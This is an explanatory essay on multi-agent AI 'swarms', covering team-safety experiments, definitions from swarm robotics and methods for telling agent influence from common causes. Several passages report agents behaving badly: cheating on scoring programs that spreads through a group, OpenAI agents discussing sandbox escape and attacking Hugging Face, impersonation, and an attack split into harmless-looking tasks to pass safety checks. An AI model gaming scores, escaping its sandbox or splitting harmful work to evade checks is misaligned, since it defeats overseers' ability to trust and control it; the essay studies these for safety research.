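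Letting each copy see the earlier answers before giving its own is a small change, but it turns the vote into a shared workspace because later answers can then depend on earlier ones. The group may then do worse, since a few early mistakes could mislead the other copies. Park and colleagues note that results on communication between agents had been mixed. Taking the best of several independent attempts gives better results as the number of attempts grows, while having agents exchange opinions may not.

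Their own experiments compared agents sharing a directory with agents working separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of *k* agents solved as many tasks as 4*k* separate agents, and the advantage grew with *k*. Another task was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents with a shared directory got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents got it down to 3,160. Both groups used the same model and number of agents, so the shared directory is the most likely explanation for the difference.

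Park and colleagues also found that separate agents could do better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. So good results are poor evidence that a group had a shared workspace. Even without a shared workspace, voting can improve on a single agent, and a group with one may perform worse than separate copies.

### What changes when nine agents replace one

Magelab's creators built it to study whether a team of agents behaves as well as a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier study by Shen and colleagues, which covered 12 tasks and found that teams could behave less ethically than individual agents.

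The standard team for the programming tasks had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the task into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The agents shared a directory, and the coders' modules had to fit together. This counts as a shared workspace among the coders, even though the agents couldn't message one another.

In one task, the team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients,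 and the average cost would be $1,445 even if the program discharged everyone else. The agents had to decide whether to miss more cases or spend more money.

Teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

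In a second task, better models did not consistently make worse teams. The agents had to build a program that recommends news articles from a collection where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from the model's capability or from how the same model's team had done on another task. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten scenarios, some ethically dubious. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent did, while most of the other models showed smaller differences.

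Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each coder was responsible for a module, but nobody was specifically responsible for making sure the finished program didn't miss patients. To test this explanation, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tried out the complete program, noticed that it was harming patients and attempted a fix. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it.

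This is fairly good evidence, though it has weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 had each run's result before it read the transcripts, which could have affected its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The adjustment is also statistical, so some other feature of the careful runs might explain both the testing and the better scores. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

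The attempts to fix the teams are more informative because the researchers changed the team's design directly. A group chat for all nine agents helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but was unreliable overall. Reviews by other agents were also unreliable, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable change was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to edit any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. With all five models, this brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought them within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

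So giving agents more ways to communicate did less for safety than deciding which of them was responsible for it. These experiments don't show that sharing a workspace makes agents less safe, because the team also differed from the single agent in other ways, including the manager's division of the work. Srinivasan and colleagues also studied only Claude models. But their results are a reason not to describe a team's output as the work of "an agent". If the sepsis program misses a patient, there may be no transcript of any agent deciding to accept that risk. The explanation may be in the manager's list of assignments, which gave eight agents one module each but didn't assign any of them to test the whole program.

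## Competing definitions of a swarm

The coders in the sepsis experiment shared a directory, but a manager decided which of them wrote which module. Many AI developers would call that team a swarm, but most biologists and roboticists who study swarms use the word only for groups that organise themselves without a manager. Some safety researchers care less about how a group is organised than about whether its members share discoveries, and the psychologist Michael Morris thinks the most famous AI "swarm" was a tribe.

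### Ants and robots

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on groups of simple, nearly identical robots with no central controller. In a 1999 book, Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz extended the term to algorithms and other problem-solving methods inspired by social insects and other animal societies.

*Swarm Intelligence in Optimization and Robotics* (Blum and Gross, 2015) describes how ants find a short route to food. Ants wander at random around the nest, leaving drops of a chemical called a pheromone. An ant that finds food carries some home, and may leave more pheromone on the way if the food is plentiful or good. Other ants prefer strongly marked paths, so they follow the trail and add to it.

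Suppose one route is half as long as another. An ant on the shorter route makes twice as many trips in the same time, so pheromone builds up there faster and attracts more ants, while evaporation gradually removes the weaker trail. The colony settles on the shorter route even though no ant has compared the two. This is an example of *stigmergy*, indirect coordination in which a trace left by one agent in the environment changes what a later agent does.

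Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from local interactions, both among the robots and with their environment. Five criteria go with the definition:

- The robots are autonomous and can act physically on the world.
- There are many of them. Most people would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm, and smaller experiments count if the method could work for larger groups.
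- They belong to a few large groups of similar robots. Robot football teams mostly fail this criterion, because somebody outside the team assigns the roles before the match.
- A single robot would find the task difficult or do it less well than a group.
- Each robot senses and communicates only locally. An engineer may broadcast the same program to all of them, but the robots may not use a global channel to coordinate.

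Şahin offered these as yardsticks for how swarm-like a system is, and warned against treating them as a checklist.

Şahin judges whether a robot is "relatively incapable" by its task, so a robot with very sophisticated hardware and software can still qualify. An ant is incapable in this sense if its prey is too heavy for it to drag home alone. An agent running on a frontier model could be too, if its task is hard enough. Individual ants can also learn and remember where they found food, which makes them cleverer than the ants in most simulations.

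The strict definition is useful because we can use it to predict how a swarm will behave. Şahin lists robustness and scalability among the advantages of the insect colonies that inspired the field. If no member is in charge and others can do the same work, destroying part of the group shouldn't stop the rest. Doubling the group shouldn't break its coordination, because each member still deals only with its neighbours.

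### How Boids flock

The standard example of a strict swarm is Boids, a simulation of flocking birds that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each simulated bird, or boid, has a position and a velocity. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, explain its three rules, which a boid applies at every time step:

1. **Separation.** It steers away from any neighbour that is too close.
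2. **Cohesion.** It steers towards the average position of its neighbours.
3. **Alignment.** It adjusts its velocity towards the average velocity of its neighbours.

The program adds these three adjustments to the boid's current velocity, usually after multiplying each by a weight. It then moves the boid and repeats the process.

For example, suppose a boid at position (0, 0) is flying due east at one metre per second, so its velocity is (1, 0). It can see 10 metres. One neighbour is at (1, 0) and another at (5, 6), both flying due north at the same speed. A fourth boid is 50 metres away, too far to affect it.

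The neighbour at (1, 0) is too close, so separation gives (−1, 0), a push to the west. The neighbours' average position is (3, 3), so cohesion gives (3, 3). Their average velocity is (0, 1), and subtracting the boid's own velocity gives (−1, 1) for alignment. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the total adjustment is (−0.4, 0.5). The boid's new velocity is (0.6, 0.5), so it has turned roughly north-east.

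When hundreds of boids do this at once, they form a flock that turns and changes shape together. If a few boids at the edge turn, their neighbours start to match them, and the turn spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the flock. The program contains no description of a flock, and no boid has information about the whole group.

### Leaders, blueprints, recipes and templates

Biologists call this kind of process *self-organisation*. In a definition Şahin quotes, Scott Camazine and colleagues say the pattern emerges "solely from numerous interactions among the lower-level components". Their book on the subject also describes four other ways a group can produce an orderly result. All four are possible for AI agents, such as a group repairing broken links on a wiki.

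| Source of the order | How it works | Agents repairing links on a wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | One member directs the others | One agent tells the rest which pages to take |
| Blueprint | Members consult a plan of the finished result | Each agent has a chart of how the repaired wiki should look |
| Recipe | Each member follows a fixed series of steps | Each agent's prompt lists the pages to repair, in order |
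| Template | A guide in the environment fixes the shape of the result | The wiki already has a table with a blank space for each corrected link |
| Self-organisation | Members respond to one another or to one another's traces | Agents mark the pages they have checked and skip those already marked |

A group can use more than one of these. In some termite species, the queen gives off a chemical that serves as a template, guiding where workers build the walls of her chamber. The workers also respond to the pheromone in freshly placed building material, so they are partly self-organising.

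Recipes are particularly important for AI agents because a developer can give the same prompt to thousands of runs. If the prompt makes every agent repair a wiki's links in alphabetical order, the agents may look well coordinated to the wiki's owner even though none has read anything the others wrote. They would follow the same order even if each worked on its own copy of the wiki.

### Any large group of agents

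Many AI developers use "swarm" for any sizeable group of agents working at the same time. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to building and training multi-agent systems, uses it more or less as a synonym for "multi-agent system". Chai's *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (2026) even includes a coordinator in its definition of a "standard swarm". Chai represents a task as steps, some of which can't start until others are finished. Whenever an agent has no more steps it can start, the coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready. OpenAI similarly promoted its Swarm library as a tool for orchestrating agents, including on hierarchical tasks.

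The loose definition is close to ordinary English, where a swarm is a large number of things, usually living ones, moving as a group. It is also easy to apply, since one can count the agents without finding out how they divided the work. It may be enough for an engineer who wants to know how much faster 50 agents will finish a job than one.

Researchers complained about loose use of "swarm" long before language models. In 2005, Şahin worried that people would attach the new term to existing methods without considering whether it fitted. Beni, who had helped introduce the terminology sixteen years earlier, called it "somewhat confusing" in *From Swarm Intelligence to Swarm Robotics*.

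The confusion matters in practice because someone who hears that an attack came from a "swarm" might wrongly assume that there is no central program to shut down. One of Chai's standard swarms, for example, would stop soon after losing its coordinator.

### A group to investigate as one

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on maths problems. Some agents learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Others tried to counter the cheats but lacked the tools to stop them. An investigator who read only one cheating agent's transcript could see that it had cheated, but might not learn where it got the method or how many others used it.

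This is the main argument for investigating agents as one unit when they share discoveries. Anderson argues more generally, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can have a dangerous ability that none of its members has, and agents that would each accept correction can form a group that resists it.

Anderson's clearest example is a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude to break an attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Each task could pass a safety check because the harm was apparent only when the tasks were viewed together. Anderson calls this a multi-agent incident but doesn't call it a swarm. People directed the campaign, so it wouldn't meet the strict definition of a swarm, but investigators would still have needed to look at the whole group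 of agents.

In a footnote, Anderson distinguishes two ways that a group could behave worse than its members would alone. Contact with the group might make each agent less safe, or the swarm might itself be an agent that is less safe than the individuals in it. A developer could test for the first by putting the group's messages into one agent's context and seeing what it does. That test might miss the second, because every agent could do its own part acceptably while the combined result was harmful. The sepsis teams were rather like this, although one can explain their failures without treating the team as an agent.

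*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* uses "swarm" for the agents on the German wiki. It describes them as probably a separate swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, even though both groups came from OpenAI and were active in some of the same weeks. In this usage, a common developer isn't enough to make agents one swarm. Contact between the agents seems to matter more, so there would be much less reason to count two swarms if new evidence showed that the groups had been exchanging messages all along.

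Sharing discoveries is a weak test for a swarm, though. Programmers around the world copy solutions from the same websites, and few people would call them a swarm. I think the safety view is best understood as advice on how widely to investigate. An investigator can follow it without claiming that the group was decentralised or even very organised.

### Tribes and organisations

Some people think "swarm" makes the agents in the Hugging Face attack sound too simple. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that they formed a tribe. In a swarm, members react to what is near them, as ants do to a neighbour's pheromones. Tribes also have a pool of common knowledge, which Morris thinks humans developed in three stages. People first imitated their peers, which created norms. They then emulated prestigious members, which created shared ideals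 and a willingness to make sacrifices for the group. Finally, they maintained past traditions, which created institutions that outlasted individual members.

Morris sees the same stages in OpenAI's agents. They invented commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to act as a unit. Some used their own computing budgets for experiments that would mainly help others. After agents began impersonating one another, they created a way to prove their identities.

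The simulated birds in Boids, a model of flocking, have no record of what happened earlier, whereas an agent joining a message board can learn from agents whose runs have ended. If a group's customs survive after all its original members have gone, the group has a shared memory that a Boids flock lacks.

But Morris's comparison with human evolution is less convincing. Morris finds it striking that the agents went through the same steps much faster than humans did. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about vetoes and identity badges, so the agents may have been applying familiar ideas instead of developing a culture from scratch. Some of the institutions were also rather limited, since the agents signed very few of their messages.

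A group can be both a swarm and a tribe. The first of Morris's stages, imitating peers, can spread by local interaction. A norm could begin with one agent marking its messages in a certain way, and spread as the agents that read them do the same. That norm would have arisen in just the way that strict definitions of a swarm require.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) instead reports that the agents "built an organization", with a hierarchy and a boss that assigned jobs. This is a stronger objection to "swarm" in the strict sense, because a boss whose assignments determined what the others did would be a leader. The agents' transcripts can help to check who followed whose instructions.

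Agents calling themselves a "swarm" is weak evidence that they are one. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents on the German wiki used the word for themselves in three of about 18,000 posts. *when models identify as a swarm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that agents in the Hugging Face attack used it too, along with "collective" and "peers". The essay focuses on the possibility that an agent that reads "swarm" on a message board may start to think of itself as a member, act accordingly, and use the word in its own messages. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, and one commenter suggests that the agents may simply have been trading favours.

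### Language models as boids and ants

Two studies from 2025 tested language models under conditions closer to the strict definition. The models they used are far behind today's, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the test designs are still informative.

Rahman and colleagues used OpenAI's Swarm library to rebuild Boids with a language model. At each time step, the model received three prompts per boid, one for each rule. Each prompt gave the positions and velocities of that boid and the others, and asked for a change in velocity. With three boids, five time steps and 30 trials, this came to 1,350 prompts.

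The ordinary version of Boids finished all 30 trials in 3.53 seconds, while the language-model version took 1,054 seconds, about 300 times as long. The language-model boids were also worse at staying together and keeping their distance, and their performance varied more. This is not very surprising, because the rules are simple arithmetic, which language models do slowly and unreliably. The trials used only three boids, too few to show much about flocking.

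In this experiment, each "agent" in the software was a rule for separation, cohesion or alignment, rather than a boid. There were three agents in the library's sense and also three boids, but the numbers matched only because Rahman and colleagues happened to simulate three boids.

They also rebuilt ant colony optimisation, a method that finds short paths by imitating ants' pheromone trails. They prompted the ants to choose paths fairly randomly in the early steps and, in the late steps, to concentrate on the path with the better ratio of pheromone to distance. Real ants settle on a path because pheromone accumulates there, but these ants were instructed when to settle, so the process is partly a recipe in Camazine's sense. If they converged on the shorter path, it would be weak evidence that the group had organised itself.

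Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, put more emphasis on keeping the agents' information local. Their test, SwarmBench, places agents on a grid where each can see only the 5 × 5 squares around it. An agent can also broadcast a short, anonymous message to those nearby. By default, its memory covers only its last five observations. The groups had five tasks:

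- Pursuit, in which they corner a moving target.
- Synchronisation, which is modelled on fireflies that flash together.
- Foraging, in which they find food and bring it to a nest.
- Flocking, in which they move as a group.
- Transport, in which they push a large obstacle away from an exit.

Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models, running each one five times on each task. Scores were generally highest on flocking. They were lowest on transport, where only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 averaged above zero. No model was best at every task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini did well at pursuit and foraging, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at synchronisation.

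Many of the failures happened because the agents had so little information. Some agents crowded around the food and blocked one another. Others formed a small cluster and exchanged messages, but told the rest of the group nothing useful. Some lost track of the nest once its location dropped out of their memory. Scores generally improved when the agents' view grew from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares, but a 7 × 7 view added little and slightly worsened performance on transport. Larger groups were better at transport, which depends on combined force, and worse at foraging, probably because of congestion.

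On several tasks, Ruan and colleagues could predict an agent's next action better from the messages it had received than from what it could see. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. This suggests that agents can influence one another a great deal without producing useful order, so evidence of interaction is not enough to show that a group is a swarm in the strict sense.

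### The points in dispute

#### Must the members be simple?

Language models are not simple in the way boids are, but under Şahin's criterion this doesn't matter as long as the task is hard for one agent. Some stricter definitions also require members to contribute to the group's task unknowingly, which would exclude agents that discuss the group's plans.

Simplicity matters even if we don't require it, because the more capable the agents are, the more evidence we need that interaction produced the result. A boid can't work out what the flock should do, so the order in a flock must come from interaction. But a capable agent may be able to plan for the whole group, and 50 copies of the same model may all arrive at the same plan. They could then divide up a wiki neatly without responding to one another.

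#### Must interaction be local?

An agent on a message board with tens of thousands of messages may read only a few of them, even if it has access to them all. Its information could then be nearly as limited as a boid's, although a board that everyone can read looks like the sort of global channel that Şahin's criteria exclude. Investigators with transcripts could check what share of the messages each agent opened.

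Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, found that how much agents can see of each other's work makes a practical difference. Groups of 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimisation problem. In some groups, every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, while in others each agent could see those of only three or six other agents. Agents that could see everything copied the best program available, and on average it took them about half as long as agents with limited visibility to reach the point where more than half the group was working on versions of the same program. The leading program was often only slightly ahead when the group committed to it.

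Cheating spread in the same way. Once one agent found a way to exploit the local scoring program, nearly all the others copied it, and over 90% of the resulting gains disappeared on a separate test. This happened in all four runs with full visibility, but sparse networks stopped the spread in 12 of 13 runs. After the fully visible groups had stalled, the sparse ones gained 5 to 16 times as much on the separate test. Each condition had only three or four runs because they were expensive, but a smaller experiment with another model and problem showed the same pattern.

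These results also complicate Morris's claim that a swarm's decentralised coordination lets a few compromised agents lead the whole group astray. In Bakker's experiment, bad behaviour spread most easily when agents could see everyone, and limiting them to a few neighbours usually contained it. A group's vulnerability may therefore depend more on who can see whom than on whether it has a leader.

#### May there be leaders?

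Only the loose definition allows leaders, but members of a decentralised group can still differ in influence. A bird that sees a hawk first may cause the whole flock to turn, and a minute later a different bird may do the same.

*SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) discusses an experiment by Pal, Wang and Buehler in which language-model agents built technology in a shared world. Nobody assigned roles, yet some agents became explorers and others builders or maintainers. The mature group had a few "local hubs" and agents that connected clusters. If specialists and hubs can develop like this, finding them in a group's records doesn't show that anyone was in charge. To show that, an investigator would need to know whether other agents followed a prominent agent's instructions and whether the work continued unchanged after that agent left.

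#### Must the order be undesigned?

On the strict definition, a designer can choose the rules that a swarm's members follow, but the group's pattern has to come from members applying those rules to one another. Swarm roboticists design their robots' rules to achieve something useful, and Reynolds chose his three rules to make boids flock. People sometimes mistakenly assume that a swarm must be out of control, perhaps because the best-known AI examples are security incidents.

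This distinction is less clear for language models, because training and prompts can both affect how they cooperate. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more inclined to defer to other agents. Such training is more like giving boids an alignment rule than telling them where to fly, so a group of these agents could still be a swarm. But if a prompt told each agent which part of a job to do, the division of labour would be a recipe, even if the agents discussed it constantly.

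## Telling interaction from separate visits to one resource

Agents that share a prompt can look well organised without interacting. Calling them a swarm, or even saying that they share a workspace, therefore requires evidence that they affected one another.

Suppose 20 agents post on the same obscure wiki in one afternoon. The table lists four possible explanations, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

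| Explanation | What happened on the wiki | What somebody would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate visits | Each agent came for reasons of its own | That the agents were there |
| Common cause | A shared model, prompt, task or event sent them all there | That the shared factor sends an agent there even when it is alone |
| Influence | Some agents acted as they did because of another agent's post | That they would have acted differently without the post |
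| Synergy | The agents together had information, or achieved something, that no member had or could achieve alone | That the result depended on the combination and not just on the best member |

Separate visits and common causes both produce an *aggregation*, a crowd whose members each came without regard to the others. A common cause doesn't rule out influence, since a shared prompt may send 20 agents to a wiki, where they start to read and answer one another's posts. But finding a common cause means that the crowd itself is no longer evidence of influence.

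### Twenty agents and two sites

Biologists have had the same problem when studying cockroaches. Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group in Brussels offered young German cockroaches two identical shelters. After 24 hours, most were usually under the same one, according to a review by Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012), *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*.

Suppose 20 agents each choose between two identical sites, A and B, by tossing a fair coin. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of choices. Exactly 18 agents choose A in 190 of them, 19 do in 20, and all 20 do in one, for a total of 211. Another 211 patterns put 18 or more agents at B. The chance that at least 18 agents choose the same site is therefore 422/1,048,576, or about 0.0004, so seeing such a crowd would be good reason to doubt that the agents were choosing this way.

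Copies of one model may well prefer the same site. Site A might come first in their search results, or its name might have appeared often in the model's training data. If each of 20 copies independently chooses A with probability 0.9, the chance that 18 or more choose it is 0.285 + 0.270 + 0.122, or about 0.68. Crowding alone does not show interaction, because here a crowd is more likely than not even though no agent knows that the others exist.

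Jeanson and colleagues demonstrate the same mistake with a simulation. They use a simple rule that Deneubourg's group proposed for when a cockroach leaves a shelter:

Q₁ = σ / (k₁ + X₁^η)

Here Q₁ is the chance of leaving shelter 1 in a given second, X₁ is the number of cockroaches there, k₁ is the attraction of the shelter itself, and η controls how strongly the presence of other cockroaches affects the chance of leaving. With the values in the review (σ = 0.06, k₁ = 6 and η = 2), a lone cockroach would leave after about two minutes on average, while one among 20 would stay for nearly two hours. A shelter that gains a few extra insects by chance therefore keeps them longer and continues to gain more. *Collective decision making by a group of cockroach like robots* describes small robots that followed a similar model and also settled collectively on one of two identical shelters.

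Jeanson and colleagues simulated 26 cockroaches, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When one shelter was ten times as attractive and η was 0, so that the insects did not respond to one another, most of them still gathered there. An observer who saw only the result could have mistaken it for a collective decision. Jeanson and colleagues therefore call the choice between identical options the "crucial test". When the shelters were identical, the insects spread out evenly at η = 0 and crowded into one shelter at η = 2. At η = 1 they responded to one another, but too weakly to make the group choose.

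Giving language models two identical options is harder, because a model may prefer a name or whichever site the prompt lists first. An experimenter can swap the names and the order at random for each agent, so that any preference for the first name on the list would send about half the agents to each site. If 18 of the 20 still ended up together, and the favoured site changed from one trial to the next, influence between the agents would be a much better explanation. The experimenter would also have to keep other conditions constant, since a search engine that promoted A on Monday and B on Tuesday would produce the same pattern.

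Another approach is to compare agents alone with agents in a group. In *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, fewer than 22% of isolated cockroaches were under a shelter after three hours, compared with more than 70% of those in groups of 10, 16 or 30. In *Conflictual influence of humidity during shelter selection of the American cockroach*, Calvo Martín, Nicolis and colleagues (2019) found that isolated cockroaches chose the wetter of two shelters, while groups chose the drier one. The insects' individual preference can't explain the groups' choice, because it would have led them to the wetter shelter.

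Interaction can also produce an even spread. Live Science's *How Cockroaches Decide Where to Hang Out* describes an experiment with 50 larvae and three shelters. When each shelter had room for more than 50, the larvae tended to crowd into one. When each could hold only 40, they typically split into two groups of about 25 and left the third shelter empty. Agents that divide up work should also spread out. If 20 agents each choose one of 20 wiki pages independently and at random, the chance that they all pick different pages is about one in 43 million. A perfect division of pages is therefore strong evidence against independent random choices, though the agents' prompts might have assigned one page to each.

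### The reflection problem

Watching more agents would not necessarily help. The economist Charles Manski calls this difficulty the *reflection problem*. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or something else moved both. Seeing a thousand more people in front of mirrors wouldn't help the observer decide.

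Manski separates *endogenous effects*, in which people respond to how common a behaviour is in their group, from *correlated effects*, in which they act alike because they have similar characteristics or circumstances. For AI agents, the first corresponds to influence between agents and the second to a common cause.

A simplified version of the model in Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows why the two are so hard to separate. Suppose all the agents in a group have the same task. Let *g* be the number of wiki edits that the task would lead each agent to make by itself, *m* the group's average number of edits, and *β* the strength of the group's influence. Each agent is expected to make

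y = βm + g

edits. The average of *y* over the group has to equal *m*, so m = g/(1 − β). If investigators see an average of 12 edits, perhaps the task accounts for all 12 and there is no influence (β = 0). Or the task accounts for six edits and β is 0.5, or for three edits and β is 0.75. All of these fit the data equally well, however many agents the investigators observe.

Manski shows that the data can sometimes distinguish them under stronger assumptions. In the linear model, for instance, it helps if agents within a group have different tasks and the mix of tasks varies between groups. But nothing else that affects behaviour can differ between the groups, and the investigator must already know which agents belong to which group, because behaviour alone can't show who was responding to whom.

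Manski complained that researchers on social effects never asked whether people could observe the groups that supposedly influenced them. This is easier to check for AI agents, because a complete transcript shows which pages entered an agent's context. If a post never entered it, and no other agent passed on the post's contents, the post can't have influenced what the agent wrote. Manski also thought researchers would have to supplement data on behaviour with controlled experiments and people's own explanations. An agent's written reasoning can serve as its explanation, though it isn't always complete.

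### If your friend jumped off a bridge

Knowing who read whose posts usually isn't enough to distinguish interaction from separate visits to one resource, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) show in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" opens with a question parents ask: if Ian's friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would Ian jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. They might also have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them to jump. Or they might both be on a collapsing bridge, where jumping is safer than staying.

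Similar people tend to form ties, which is called *homophily*. It can look like influence when an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for thrills, affects both who becomes friends and how they behave. If Joey jumps off a bridge, that is evidence that he likes thrills. Ian is Joey's friend, so he probably likes thrills too and is more likely than most people to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's later behaviour even if Joey has no effect on him. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data can't separate homophily from contagion, in which one person's behaviour does affect another's, unless researchers make strong assumptions or record the relevant traits.

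An agent's task can act as the unrecorded trait. Suppose two agents looking for cheap flights to Lisbon both read a wiki page about fares. One posts a trick for finding lower prices, and an hour later the other uses the same trick. The task led both agents to the page, and it may also have led the second agent to the trick without the first agent's post.

One-way ties don't reliably distinguish influence from shared background. Some researchers thought they might, because if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should mainly run from Joey to Ian, while a shared background should affect them equally. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with shared traits and no influence, and the one-way pattern still appeared. It can arise if the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. This is a particular risk on message boards, where later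 agents read earlier ones but not the reverse, because the agents that arrive early may have larger budgets or easier tasks.

To restore the distinction, researchers have to record either all the parts of the shared trait that affect behaviour or all the parts that affect who is tied to whom. This is hard to do for human friendships, but a developer may be able to do it for agents by recording each one's model, prompt, tools and search results. An even better method is for the developer to choose at random which agents see a post. The developer can also rerun an agent from the same point as often as the budget allows, including in experiments that would be unethical to repeat on people.

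### What an agent could only have learned by reading

Outsiders can sometimes show influence without an experiment, if one agent uses information that was available only in another's post. Suppose an agent posts a random 12-digit code and another agent later enters it on a different site. The chance of guessing the code is one in a trillion, so the second agent almost certainly got it from the post or a copy of it. General advice, such as "try the mobile version of the site", would be much weaker evidence because another copy of the model could easily come up with it independently.

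The investigator also has to check that the information had no other source, because two agents may repeat the same password after finding it in the same public file. Logging in with the password is stronger evidence than repeating it, because it shows that the post affected what the agent did, not only that the agent read it.

A large number of replies can be weak evidence of interaction, as Moltbook shows. By 6 October 2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) had collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that many agents reacting to the same popular posts can look social even if they don't engage with one another, and finds that the site's early activity was more like this than like sustained conversation. *The Moltbook Illusion* finds that 93.8% of comments replied directly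 to a post instead of to another comment. This is evidence against long conversations but not against influence, because an agent that answers a post's particular argument has responded to it even if the exchange ends there.

Changes in behaviour after reading are another clue to interaction. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies. Both results are consistent with influence, but they could have other causes. An agent with a new interest might write better posts and more of them, and an argumentative topic could provoke the early and the late hostility separately. Researchers could test for influence in the second case by hiding some hostile posts from a random half of the agents and comparing the replies.

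The best test for a single agent is to rerun it from the moment before it opened the page, under different conditions. Suppose an experimenter makes 300 copies of the agent at that point. A hundred see the real page, a hundred see an empty one, and a hundred see a shuffled one, in which the posts have the same length and style but the useful details are in the wrong places. The experimenter then counts how many agents in each group use a particular workaround.

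| Real page | Empty page | Shuffled page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 | 69 | The agents would have used the workaround anyway |
| 70 | 5 | 6 | The specific information on the page made the difference |
| 70 | 5 | 65 | Seeing a busy page was enough, whatever its details |

The numbers are invented, but they show why an empty page isn't a sufficient control. Agents may try harder or take more risks just because other agents seem to be doing so. That would still be influence, even though no agent learned anything specific from another.

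### When a trace counts

In stigmergy, one agent influences another by leaving a trace in the environment that changes what the later agent does. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, credits the idea to the entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who proposed it in 1959 to explain how insects coordinate their work. The result of one task stimulates the next, so the insects do the tasks in the right order without a plan or direct contact.

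*Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (Paredes García, 2026) describes mathematically how agents interact through a shared medium, such as a wiki page. When an agent takes action *a* while the medium is in state *m*, the medium changes to state U(m, a). Another agent *i* observes the new state as O_i(U(m, a)), and its response rule R_i turns that observation into an action or into doing nothing. If agent *i* acts, the medium changes again and the cycle can repeat.

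Paredes García counts any visible change in the medium as a trace if it is capable of affecting a later observation. Showing that stigmergy took place requires more, because the observation has to make a difference to what the agent does:

R_i(O_i(U(m, a))) ≠ R_i(O_i(m))

The formula means that agent *i* acts differently with the trace than it would have without it. If an agent leaves a tick on a wiki and the next agent sees it but ignores it, the tick is a trace but hasn't coordinated anything. The formula assumes that an agent always responds to an observation in the same way. A language model doesn't, so an experimenter would have to compare how often the model takes the action with and without the trace.

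Heylighen's definition allows a trace to stimulate later work by the same agent, so a persistent agent's notes to itself can count as stigmergy without any interaction between agents. An investigator should therefore check which agent left a trace as well as whether the trace had an effect.

How long traces last also matters. An ant trail evaporates unless other ants renew it, and Paredes García represents this with a decay operator that weakens traces between steps. Most wikis have nothing similar. If an agent writes "I'm checking reference 12" and its run then ends, the note could keep other agents away from reference 12 for months.

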